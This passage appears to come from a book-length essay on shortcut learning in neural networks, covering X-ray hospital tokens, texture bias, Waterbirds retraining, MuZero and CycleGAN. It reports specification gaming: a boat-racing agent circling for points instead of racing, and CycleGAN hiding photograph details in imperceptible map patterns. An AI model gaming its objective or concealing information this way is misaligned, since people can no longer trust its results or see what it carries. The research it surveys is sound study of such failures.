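Discriminative value doesn't fully explain this. A feature that is right 80% of the time allows an average loss of 0.50 nats at best, compared with 0.33 for one that is right 90% of the time, so a network that used only the easy feature would still have had a lot to gain from the hard one. But gradient descent follows the slope at the network's current position, and early in training there may be hardly any slope towards an exclusive-or. With only 256 training cases, the network may also have memorised the ones that the easy feature got wrong, after which learning the hard feature would no longer have reduced the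 training loss.

How easily a network could use a feature was partly visible before training began. In a second set of experiments, Hermann and Lampinen used pictures of coloured, textured shapes in which two of the three properties predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. In untrained networks with random weights, colour was also the easiest property to read with a linear probe, followed by shape and then texture.

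In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They criticise Pezeshki and colleagues for a notion of strength that mixes the two.

Enlarging a feature in the input makes it more available. Suppose colour in the tomato model took the values $+4$ and $-4$ instead of $+1$ and $-1$. The gradient for its weight would be four times as large, and each change in the weight would move the output four times as far. Colour's contribution to the margin would therefore grow sixteen times as fast at first.

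Hermann and colleagues generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was less predictive but more available. The best possible classifier would use both, so they measured bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance on it. Networks relied mainly on the shortcut when it was sufficiently more available than the core feature. The bias was larger in networks with more layers.

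Linear models showed relatively little bias. That makes sense because a linear classifier's loss has no separate local minima where training can get stuck, so learning one feature first matters less if training goes on long enough. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias, and Hermann and colleagues used several approximations to derive the same contrast mathematically for wide two-layer networks.

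Hermann and colleagues used pictures that each contained a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape giving a clue to the label. A standard convolutional network relied too heavily on the circle's colour when the circle was four times as large as the square, even if that colour was the less reliable clue. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may be why networks often classify a photograph by its background, which usually covers more pixels than the object. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

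Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that a network trained on coloured digits learned colour quickly but later came to rely mainly on digit shape. Adding random noise to the pictures made the network rely more on colour, while training on smaller batches made it rely less on colour. Their theory attributes the second effect to the randomness of small batches, which helps keep training from settling on the shortcut. However, the theory assumes that the network already contains separate parts for colour and shape, so it doesn't explain how a network comes to represent shape.

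### The tanks that probably never fooled anyone

In the best-known story about a shortcut, the army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network works perfectly on photographs that the researchers held back for testing, but fails completely when the Pentagon tries it on new ones. The photographer had taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and the pictures without them on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

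Gwern collected versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that it probably never happened. The versions differ in nearly every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the project takes place in the 1960s, the 1980s or during the Gulf War. In some versions the tanks were photographed in sunshine, and in one the only other difference between the two sets of photos is how the film was developed. None of the versions can be traced to an original report.

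The most likely source of the tank rumour is a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled in 2013 that, about fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk on a network that could find tanks in photographs. He suggested there that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern found no evidence that anyone ever showed he was right. Gwern thinks the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, whose group processed its photographs in a way that removed absolute brightness, so their system may have been unable to make this mistake. The army then classified the final reports, so nobody could correct the rumour.

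Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell dogs from wolves by the snow in the background. They wanted to find out whether people would notice that the classifier was bad. By 2017, a writer was describing it as a network that had gone wrong by accident.

Gwern accepts that biased datasets cause real failures but thinks the tank story exaggerates them. Developers now randomly vary the brightness of training images, and they usually start from networks already trained on a million varied photographs. Heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influence the answer, would also reveal a network that had learned only brightness. When dataset bias does affect a classifier, it usually lowers its accuracy without making it useless. In one comparison, an older type of car detector scored 57% on images from its own dataset and 36% on images from another. Gwern also asks why,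 if the problem is so serious, people keep repeating a fictional story instead of giving real examples.

### The hospital in the X-ray

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems, including 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health. They trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia, then tested them on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training data.

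Geirhos and colleagues, who retell the case, report that the network performed surprisingly poorly at new hospitals. It could identify the hospital system an X-ray came from with almost perfect accuracy, for example from the hospital-specific metal token that staff place on the patient or the plate. Pneumonia was more common in X-rays from some hospitals than from others, so identifying the hospital helped the network predict the diagnosis.

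A hypothetical example shows how much such a clue can help. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, with 300 cases of pneumonia at A and 10 at B. A program that looks only at the token and gives every patient from A a higher risk would reduce the cross-entropy by about 23%, compared with a program that gives everyone the same risk. It would also correctly rank a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 78% of the time, with ties settled by a coin flip. That figure would fall to 50% within either hospital, and the program would be useless at a third hospital with a different token.

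Position separated the stars from the moons completely, but the token leaves most of the loss in place because it doesn't show which 300 patients at hospital A are ill. Training therefore still strongly rewards the use of information from the lungs. Starvation can't be the whole explanation here, and a network may well learn both features. The hospital is also a reasonable clue, since a doctor would consider pneumonia more likely in a patient from a ward with many pneumonia cases. Using it becomes a problem when the developers report a score from pooled hospitals as if it measured skill at reading X-rays.

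Recent papers describe many such clues. *RoentMod* (2026), which presents a tool that edits chest X-rays to expose shortcuts, lists three well-established sources. Markers on the image can reveal the hospital or ward, the body can reveal the patient's age and sex, and devices such as pacemakers and tubes can reveal that doctors have already found something. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) gives the example of chest drains, which networks have used as a sign of a collapsed lung. Drains are a treatment for a collapsed lung, so such a network does best on patients who are already being treated. The paper also mentions hip fracture data in which the identity of the scanner predicted the label perfectly, and it warns that developers now build many medical systems on the same large pre-trained networks, so a single shortcut can spread to all of them.

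These failures can be hard to detect. *Mask of Truth* (2025) covered parts of medical images and measured how well networks could still classify them. For chest X-rays, the scores gave strong evidence that the networks used irrelevant regions. For eye photographs used to detect glaucoma, the scores showed no sign of a shortcut, even though other checks raised doubts. Heat maps were not a reliable safeguard, because they can highlight the right part of the eye when the network is using the wrong feature there. This weakens Gwern's argument that standard diagnostics would catch such a network, at least where the shortcut and the disease are in the same place.

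More data may not help either, because adding X-rays from the same sources also adds more of the same text labels and patient positions. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a review from one year into the COVID-19 pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and it names shortcut learning as a major reason. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026) cites COVID-19 detectors that relied on text markers and borders, and addresses networks whose predictions still shift when the frame around the X-ray changes.

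Gwern is right that people should use documented examples, and there are now plenty. The harm so far may largely be that hospitals could not use the models, rather than that the models misdiagnosed patients. *RoentMod* reports that hospitals have been slow to adopt these systems, partly because they do poorly on unfamiliar data.

### Texture and shape

The claim that image classifiers rely on texture has much better evidence than the tank story, but researchers have had to revise it too. In 2019, Geirhos, Rubisch and others showed people and ImageNet-trained convolutional networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The networks tended to answer "elephant", while people tended to answer "cat". Many researchers concluded that such networks are inherently biased towards texture.

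Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in that test. The textures also carried colour and bits of outline. They filled the whole picture, while the shape occupied only part of it, and Hermann and colleagues showed that such a difference in area can by itself change what a network relies on. Finally, the people in the test answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

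Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of making two kinds conflict. They smoothed pictures to remove texture, turned them grey to remove colour, and cut them into tiles and shuffled the tiles to disrupt shape. Shuffling nine large tiles breaks up the overall outline, while shuffling 36 small ones also breaks up parts such as an ear or a wheel. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of what the same person or network achieved on intact pictures. ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network.

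| Change to the picture | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine shuffled tiles | 97 | 83 | 94 | 96 |
| 36 shuffled tiles | 76 | 28 | 62 | 76 |
| Smoothed texture | 98 | 80 | 87 | 95 |
| No colour | 100 | 92 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. The figures support this less firmly than they seem to, because the tests removed less texture than shape. By the measures the team used to check its method, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left only about 18% of the shape. Stronger smoothing might have hurt the network's performance more. Shuffling also creates false edges where tiles meet. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no method can remove one feature completely and leave the others intact.

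The disagreement is also partly about words, since a patch of fur with part of an ear in it could count as texture or as local shape. Both studies' results are consistent with a network that relies heavily on small patterns and less on how they fit together. Burgert and colleagues do refute the idea that the architecture makes this reliance unavoidable. The two ResNet-50 networks in the table have the same design, and better training more than doubled the score on 36 tiles. Some of that gain may come from training on pictures with missing or altered patches, which resemble the test images.

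The features a network relies on also depend on its training data. Burgert and colleagues trained the same kind of network on medical and satellite images. The medical networks depended more on colour, which is highly informative in pictures of skin and stained tissue. The satellite networks depended more on texture, which is a sensible way to recognise a field or a residential area. Texture is a shortcut only where it stops being a reliable sign of what people want to recognise.

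Sometimes people can't recognise the useful patterns at all. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) blacked out 95% of each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, keeping the pixels that mattered most to a given network. The network classified the remaining pixels as accurately as the full pictures and slightly more confidently, though people could see nothing meaningful in them. New networks trained only on these pixels also did well on test pictures reduced in the same way, so Carter and colleagues call the patterns valid statistics of the collection.

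That last step needs some caution, because a network selected which pixels to keep, and the selection itself may have revealed the class. The patterns were also specific to the network that selected them. One network scored 94.8% on its own selection, but a second network with the same design and different random starting weights scored only 25.8% on the same pixels.

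## Erased, unused or hidden: what becomes of information the objective does not reward

A classifier might label a duck as a land bird because the duck is standing in a forest. The network may not have learned to recognise ducks, or it may recognise the duck but give the forest more weight. These two problems produce the same wrong answer but need different remedies. Developers can often get a network to use a feature it has already learned with a few hundred pictures, but teaching it a new feature requires more training on different data.

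So a system's behavior isn't enough to show that training discarded something. The probes of CLIP's embeddings suggested that a model can hold information its usual score doesn't measure. To find out whether that is common, researchers have to look inside a system or retrain part of it.

### A new last layer for an old network

Most image classifiers end in a very simple calculation. Everything before the last layer turns a picture $x$ into a list of features $\varphi(x)$, which in a ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers. The last layer then takes a weighted sum:

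$$f(x) = w \cdot \varphi(x)$$

Training normally sets the weights $w$ and the parameters inside $\varphi$ together. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network as usual, then kept $\varphi$ fixed, discarded $w$ and fitted new weights to a small set of pictures in which the shortcut didn't work. If $\varphi(x)$ held no information about the intended feature, no choice of weights could beat guessing on such pictures.

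Their main test used Waterbirds, a dataset that other researchers made by pasting birds cut from photographs onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell water birds from land birds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a water bird on land or a land bird on water, so the background is a good shortcut. Researchers usually report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird type and background the classifier handles worst.

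An ordinary network had an average accuracy of 98.1% but only 74.9% on its worst group. Replacing its last layer with a new one fitted to about 500 balanced pictures raised accuracy on the worst group to 92.9%. This was slightly better than Group DRO, which reached 91.4%. Group DRO trains the whole network with extra weight on the worst group and needs to know the group of every training picture. Average accuracy with the new layer fell to 94.2%, because the background had been a useful clue for most pictures.

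In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues changed the pictures instead of the last layer. They trained a network without any of the 240 exceptions, so the background predicted the label perfectly, and the network scored 38.4% on its worst group. It scored 94% when they put the same test birds on a plain grey background, so it could already recognise the birds.

The network's output for a whole picture was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. If a duck adds 2 to the "water bird" score and a forest subtracts 3, the total is −1 and the network misclassifies the picture, even though it would classify the duck alone correctly.

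### Where the bird features came from

The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence about training on biased data than it seems, because the network had already learned from the million photographs in ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues found that features learned from ImageNet alone gave 88.7% accuracy on the worst group once they had a suitable last layer. A network trained from random weights on Waterbirds alone scored 6.9%, and a new last layer raised this only to 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

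Most of the knowledge about birds therefore came from ImageNet. Training on biased pictures didn't erase it, and even improved it slightly, but the experiment doesn't show that a network would learn to recognise birds from the biased pictures alone. There may also have been too few biased pictures for a network to learn this.

CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour, is much larger. When a network that started from random weights was given a new last layer, its accuracy on its worst group rose from 39.8% to 85.0%, so it must have learned a good deal about hair from the biased data. But gender was only a partial shortcut, because about a quarter of the women in the training data are blond, and the network couldn't sort them from the other women without using their hair.

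Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits is easier to interpret, because they could vary the strength of the shortcut. They trained a small network from random starting weights to sort handwritten digits into five classes, each with its own colour. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| How often colour matched the class in training | Original last layer | New last layer |
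|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85 | 94 |
| 90% | 66 | 93 |
| 95% | 41 | 92 |
| 99.5% | 0 | 80 |
| 100% | 0 | 77 |

A network trained on digits whose colour was unrelated to their class scored 94.5%. When colour matched the class 95% of the time, then, the network no longer used shape reliably but still had nearly all the information it needed to do so. At higher match rates, it retained less of that information. This is roughly what one would expect from discriminative value, since shape is less useful when colour alone can classify more of the digits. But even when colour always matched the class and shape could contribute almost nothing, the network scored 77% with a new last layer.

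Some of that 77% may not come from anything the network learned about digits. Hermann and Lampinen could read shape and colour to some extent from networks with random weights, so a good score after retraining can come from features that any network would have.

Kirichenko and colleagues measured this effect on another set of pictures, Dominoes. The top half of each picture shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the shortcut. The bottom half always agrees with the label and shows either a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. For comparison, they trained a network only on the zeros and ones, then gave it a new last layer for the full pictures. It told coats from dresses 92.1% of the time, though the rest of the network had not been trained on clothes, and cars from trucks 61.4% of the time.

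When the top half predicted the label perfectly, a network trained on the full pictures had features for clothes and vehicles that were about as good as those of a network trained only on the zeros and ones. Apparently it had learned nothing more about coats or cars, though it had learned something about sevens and nines, scoring 99% against 92%. The neglected feature can therefore really be missing when the shortcut is perfect. When one picture in a hundred broke the pattern, the network trained on the full pictures did better than the comparison network on all three tasks.

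### A network that keeps one feature out of two

A network given a new last layer may do well on a task but still do worse than one trained for that task from the start. In *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) use a counterexample with four points to show that a network trained on a mixture of tasks can lack features it needs for one of them.

The points lie to the east, west, north and south of a centre. The feature $\varphi_1$ measures how far east a point is, and $\varphi_2$ measures how far north. The east and west points belong to the positive class, and the north and south points belong to the negative class. Each of the four sub-tasks leaves out one point, and the table gives the share of each point in each sub-task.

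| Point | $\varphi_1$ | $\varphi_2$ | Class | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | +1 | 0 | positive | 50% | – | 25% | 25% |
| West | −1 | 0 | positive | – | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| North | 0 | +1 | negative | 25% | 25% | 50% | – |
| South | 0 | −1 | negative | 25% | 25% | – | 50% |

One feature is enough to solve any single task. For example, the rule "positive if $\varphi_1 > 0.5$" is always right in task A, and the rule "negative if $\varphi_2 > 0.5$" is always right in task C.

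The mixture contains all four points, and no straight line separates east and west from north and south. The best linear rule therefore misclassifies only the rarest point. Suppose tasks A to D make up 35%, 15%, 30% and 20% of the mixture. West is then the rarest point, with 20% of the cases, and the rule "positive if $\varphi_1 > 0.5$" gets the other 80% right without using $\varphi_2$. Yang and colleagues assume that training drops features that don't reduce the error further, so the network keeps only $\varphi_1$.

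A developer now fits a new last layer for each task. The layer solves task A, and it solves task B with the rule "positive if $\varphi_1 < -0.5$". But in task C, $\varphi_1$ is 0 for north, +1 for east and −1 for west, so no threshold can separate north from both east and west. The new layer gets at most 75% right, whereas a network trained on task C alone would get everything right. Task D fails in the same way. If north or south had been the rarest point, the network would have kept $\varphi_2$ and failed on tasks A and B instead.

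Strictly speaking, though, the network in this example hasn't lost the information. The square of $\varphi_1$ is 1 for both positive points and 0 for both negative ones, so $\varphi_1$ alone determines every answer, but not in a form that a linear last layer can use.

Yang and colleagues reply that fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters of a trained network a little, has much the same limit. If the parameters move from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ and the change is small, the new output is approximately

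$$f(x;\theta') \approx f(x;\theta) + \sum_j (\theta'_j - \theta_j)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_j}(x;\theta)$$

In light fine-tuning, the derivatives can be treated as fixed, so fine-tuning only chooses how to weight them. This approximation gets worse as the parameters move further.

The example also works only if the network drops $\varphi_2$ altogether. If the loss were cross-entropy instead of a count of errors, the best linear rule for this mixture would give $\varphi_2$ some weight. So the counterexample proves that a network with a strong preference for few features can miss something it needs, but it doesn't establish how strong that preference is in practice.

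### Gaps after retraining, and gains from joining networks

Some of the practical evidence comes from the Dominoes pictures, in which a shortcut works 99% of the time. Yang and colleagues report that a network trained directly to tell coats from dresses was right 97% of the time, while one trained on the biased pictures and then given a new last layer was right 94% of the time. For cars and trucks, the figures were 90% and 81%.

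Kirichenko and colleagues described the same results as almost matching the optimum, whereas Yang and colleagues see a loss that retraining can't repair. Both descriptions are defensible. A drop in accuracy from 97% to 94% sounds small but doubles the number of errors, and a drop from 90% to 81% nearly doubles it.

The comparison isn't quite even, however. The figures of 97% and 90% seem to come from networks trained and tested on pictures with the top half blacked out, an easier task than learning to ignore a digit. The new last layers also had only a small, balanced set of pictures to learn from.

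The clothing result is weak evidence either way, because a network that had never seen clothes already reached 92.1%. The vehicle result is more informative. A network that had never seen a vehicle reached 61.4%, direct training reached 90%, and training on the biased pictures closed about two-thirds of that gap. The information needed to close the rest was missing, or at least a linear layer could not recover it.

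Joining several networks gives a different kind of evidence. Zhang and Bottou had earlier trained four ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, identical except for their random seeds, and concatenated their features. Yang and colleagues repeated this with a fixed training budget, so each of the four networks got only a quarter of the steps. In both cases, the researchers then fitted a last layer for each of several datasets, including iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals sorted by species) and CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

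| Features | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large network | 77.6 | 37.3 | 72.7 |
| Four joined networks, same total size | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 |
| One ResNet-50, 450,000 steps | 78.4 | 33.7 | 71.0 |
| Four joined ResNet-50s, 100,000 steps each | 78.3 | 42.9 | 76.8 |

Joining the networks makes little difference on ImageNet but helps a lot elsewhere, probably because each network learned a different set of features that was good enough for ImageNet. Once a network had one such set, the other networks' features would have lowered its loss very little, so it didn't learn them, though some would have been useful for telling plants apart. Carter and colleagues' finding that the pixels that were informative for one network were of little use to another with different starting weights also supports this explanation.

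Two things may exaggerate the effect. Four joined ResNet-50s give the last layer four times as many features as one, which could help it distinguish many species even if the networks had learned much the same things. Yang and colleagues also don't report results for a single network stopped at 100,000 steps, so shorter training may account for some of the gain in their own experiment.

In one genomics comparison, the best networks trained directly on a set of tasks scored 0.761 on average, while the best pre-trained model scored 0.725. Features missing from the pre-trained model may explain the gap, but the models differ in many other ways that could also explain it.

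The two papers reach different conclusions mostly because they test for different things, and a network can easily pass one test and fail the other. Kirichenko and colleagues test whether a network contains one known feature in a form good enough to make a single distinction. Yang and colleagues test whether it contains everything a later task might need.

Kirichenko and colleagues' own texture experiments show that retraining only the last layer can achieve much less than training the whole network. On pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, a standard ResNet-50 answered by shape 21% of the time. Retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81%. Last-layer retraining is therefore worth trying when developers know which feature a network neglects, but the network may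 not have fully learned that feature.

### MuZero: a model of the game that predicts only what matters for the score

Neglecting information was a side effect in these classifiers, but the designers of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, allowed it on purpose. MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, used the rules of Go or chess to work out what would happen after each possible move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero learns its own substitute for the rules.

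MuZero's first network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, computes the next hidden state, and predicts the reward for that action. The third takes any hidden state and computes its *value*, which is the reward to expect from there on, and a *policy*, which gives each action a probability. MuZero plans by trying out sequences of actions in this model before it makes a real move.

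To train the model, the program takes a stretch of a game that MuZero has played, runs the model through the same actions and compares the predictions with what happened. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[\, l^r(u_k, r_k) + l^v(z_k, v_k) + l^p(\pi_k, p_k) \,\right]$$

The three terms measure errors in the predicted reward $r_k$, value $v_k$ and policy $p_k$ at step $k$. The target $u_k$ is the actual reward from the game, $z_k$ is an estimate of the value based on later rewards, and $\pi_k$ shows how often the search tried each action. The model predicted $K = 5$ steps ahead.

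No term in MuZero's training loss compares the hidden state with the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues stress that the hidden state does not have to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. In a racing game, it could leave out the clouds, because they have no effect on the score.

MuZero predicts only what planning needs. It did slightly better than AlphaZero at Go and beat the previous best program on 42 of 57 Atari games. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this choice of what to predict as the reason for MuZero's importance. Predicting every pixel would use much of a network's capacity on details like clouds.

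The idea behind this is *value equivalence*. A model is value-equivalent to a game if every plan earns the same total reward in the model as in the game. For a sequence of $h$ actions from the same starting point, this means

$$\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k \hat{r}_k = \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_k$$

where $\hat{r}_k$ is the predicted reward, $r_k$ the real one, and $\gamma$ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The full definition specifies a set of policies for which the model has to be right. A model could predict the score correctly for a driver who stays on the road and be badly wrong about one who cuts across the grass. To guarantee that planning finds the best policy, the model has to be right about every policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation.

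He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how close MuZero gets to this. They trained 80 agents on three games: Cart Pole, in which the player balances a pole on a cart, a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and Atari's Breakout. They compared the rewards each agent's model predicted with those the real game would have given.

The model was almost exact over a step or two of the agent's own way of playing, but its error grew steadily over 5 or 10 steps and was larger for action sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also badly wrong about the policy the same agent had learned by the end. This matters for planning because a search can't find a better way to play if the model scores it wrongly.

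MuZero's search normally favours actions to which its policy gives a high probability. He and colleagues removed this guidance and let the search treat all actions equally, using only the learned model to estimate how a game would continue. Planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search using the real game instead of the model. The policy therefore not only saves time but also keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is fairly accurate.

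It is less clear how much the objective is to blame. MuZero learns from games it has played, and any model is likely to be less accurate about actions it has rarely seen. He and colleagues suspect that a model also trained to predict the screen would do better when data are scarce, because it would learn more from each frame, but they didn't test this.

EfficientZero, a later version of MuZero, takes an approach between the two. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it adds a term to the loss that compares the hidden state the model predicts with the one it computes from the next real screen. This gives the model more to learn from at every step, but the hidden state still doesn't have to include the clouds.

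The three games are also much simpler than Go, where Schrittwieser and colleagues had a more encouraging result. With up to ten seconds of search per move, about a hundred times as much as in training, MuZero still played as well as AlphaZero did with the true rules. But the policy guided that search, so the result doesn't show that the model would be accurate about moves MuZero seldom considers. None of this shows that the clouds are absent from the hidden state either, since the loss allows MuZero to drop them but doesn't reward it for doing so.

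### CycleGAN: the photograph hidden in the map

MuZero's loss never asks for the picture back. CycleGAN's does, and the result was that a map contained details nobody could see in it. CycleGAN translates between two kinds of picture, such as aerial photographs and street maps, and it can learn from photographs and maps of different places. One network, $F$, turns a photograph into a map, and another, $G$, turns a map into a photograph. Two more networks learn to tell real pictures from generated ones, and the loss penalises $F$ and $G$ when their pictures look fake. A further part of the loss requires each picture to survive the round trip:

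$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x \rVert + \lVert F(G(y)) - y \rVert$$

Here $x$ is a photograph and $y$ a map. Without this part, $F$ could turn every photograph into a convincing map of somewhere else. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) explains that the map was supposed to encode the photograph's content "semantically", in visible elements such as roads and buildings.

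"CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography" describes a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. The model then received a new photograph that included a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map it produced showed plain grey there, with no visible trace of the dots. But when the generator $G$ turned the map back into a photograph, the dots reappeared in exactly the right places.

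Chu and colleagues increased the contrast in parts of the map that looked blank and found a fine pattern that real maps don't have. They then added random noise to the map. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint for people to notice, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as stronger noise. Saving the map as a JPEG also ruined the reconstruction, but noise that varied smoothly across the map did much less harm. So most of the information about the photograph was in faint differences between neighbouring pixels, not in the features people would recognise as a map.

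Many photographs share the same map, differing only in details like roof colours and the positions of trees. If $F$ drew an ordinary map, $G$ would have to guess these details, and the loss would penalise each wrong guess. The loss therefore rewarded $F$ for putting the details into the map, as long as the result still looked like a map. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 brightness values. Storing one bit in each, by choosing between two neighbouring levels, would hold about 24 kilobytes, enough for a small compressed photograph.

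Chu and colleagues found that they could make $G$ produce almost any photograph by changing an arbitrary map imperceptibly, and that the necessary change got smaller as training went on. $F$ learned to encode information in faint signals and $G$ became more sensitive to them, because the loss rewarded the two networks together for reconstructing the original image.

This is a fairly pure case of specification gaming. CycleGAN satisfied the round-trip requirement without learning the visible correspondence the requirement was meant to encourage. Chu and colleagues say that the model learned to "cheat", though it did not intend to deceive anyone.

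"CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography" suggests giving the map an extra channel to hold the details openly, or somehow preventing the networks from hiding them. Preventing the hiding might produce better maps, but the photo reconstructed from the map still couldn't be exact, because an ordinary street map doesn't show the dots on a roof.

### Language-model training as lossy compression

JPEG compression drops fine variation that people hardly notice, but $G$ depended on that variation. Which information can be safely dropped depends on how the result will be used, as with CLIP's embeddings.

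Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, a companion essay to a 2026 research paper, applies this idea to language models. Developers train a model on tens of terabytes of text and end up with a file measured in gigabytes. Lossless compression can't shrink text nearly that much, so the model can't have kept everything word for word. The objective determines what is worth keeping, and at first the objective is to predict the next word, so training favours information that helps with prediction.

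The underlying theory, the *information bottleneck*, makes this precise. Let $X$ be the input, $Z$ the model's internal representation of it, and $Y$ what the model has to predict. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the average number of bits that $Z$ reveals about $X$. A good compression makes

$$I(X;Z) - \beta \, I(Z;Y)$$

as small as possible, where $\beta$ says how much a bit about the target is worth compared with a bit of storage. The formula rewards a representation for dropping anything about the input that doesn't help to predict the target. According to Conklin, the paper's measurements show that language models learn a close to optimal compression of internet text in this sense. If so, it would support the general claim that training sheds information the objective doesn't reward.

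Scores averaged over all the text would not show which information a model has lost. Suppose a model forgets the name of a small town's mayor and loses 10 bits whenever the name comes up, which is once in a billion words. The average loss is 0.00000001 bits per word, too little to notice. Two models could have the same scores and know the names of different mayors. Conklin accepts this, and argues that we should ask whether the compression preserved the right structure, not whether the model memorised a given fact. A table in the essay lists what each format loses, and the entry for language models is a question mark.

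Conklin also argues that post-training changes what the model compresses for. Once the objective is to produce answers that people prefer, $Y$ changes, and the model discards information that only helped it continue ordinary text. That may be right, but the Waterbirds classifiers are a reason for caution. Further training on the biased pictures changed what a network relied on but left its older knowledge of birds intact, and a measure of what the network used would have missed that knowledge. Finding out whether a language model has lost a particular fact requires testing for that fact, and a failed test may only mean that the fact is in a form the test can't detect.

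## Game-playing agents: what the reward leaves out is sacrificed

A classifier can ignore a detail without doing harm, but an agent acts, so its omissions can do damage. If the reward leaves out something that people value, an agent may give it up to score higher, as the bus driver did with the passengers at the stops. The classic examples come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions in a game or simulator, receives rewards along the way, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a high total.

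### The boat that circled

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would think the aim is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that an agent that scored well would also race well.

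Three targets in one lagoon reappeared after a boat knocked them over. The agent learned to drive in a large circle there, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, and it never finished the race. It still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than a boat could by completing the course normally.

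Suppose a boat race has 60 targets along its route and takes three minutes to complete. A boat that follows the route hits 20 targets a minute until it finishes. A boat that circles, hitting three targets every five seconds, gets 36 a minute for as long as the game lasts. Circling is then the best strategy for this reward, and a better learning algorithm would only make the boat circle more reliably.

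Whether this counts as a failure depends on what researchers are using the game for. Krakovna and colleagues point out that researchers who only want to test a learning algorithm don't need to care whether it wins through a loophole. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games, where the circling boat would have outscored one that raced.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for the targets as a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. The label is a little loose, since the points came with the game and OpenAI did not add them to help the agent learn. But it suggests a repair. A shaping reward leaves the best strategy unchanged if it is *potential-based*, which means that each step earns

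$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after the step, $\Phi$ is a number that depends only on the situation, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Let $\Phi$ be the boat's position along the course in metres, and ignore the discount. Ten metres forward then earn 10, and ten metres back cost 10. A boat that circles back to where it started has earned nothing.

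OpenAI proposed other fixes but did not report testing any of them on the boat. The agent could imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate its attempts, and a few ratings might have been enough to stop the circling. Or the agent could learn the usual goal of such games by playing many similar ones. OpenAI saw a risk in this last idea, because an agent that had played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn that leaving the road never matters much. Later language models partly support the idea, since they have learned from text what a race is for, while the boat agent had only the score to learn from.

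### The robot that flipped the brick

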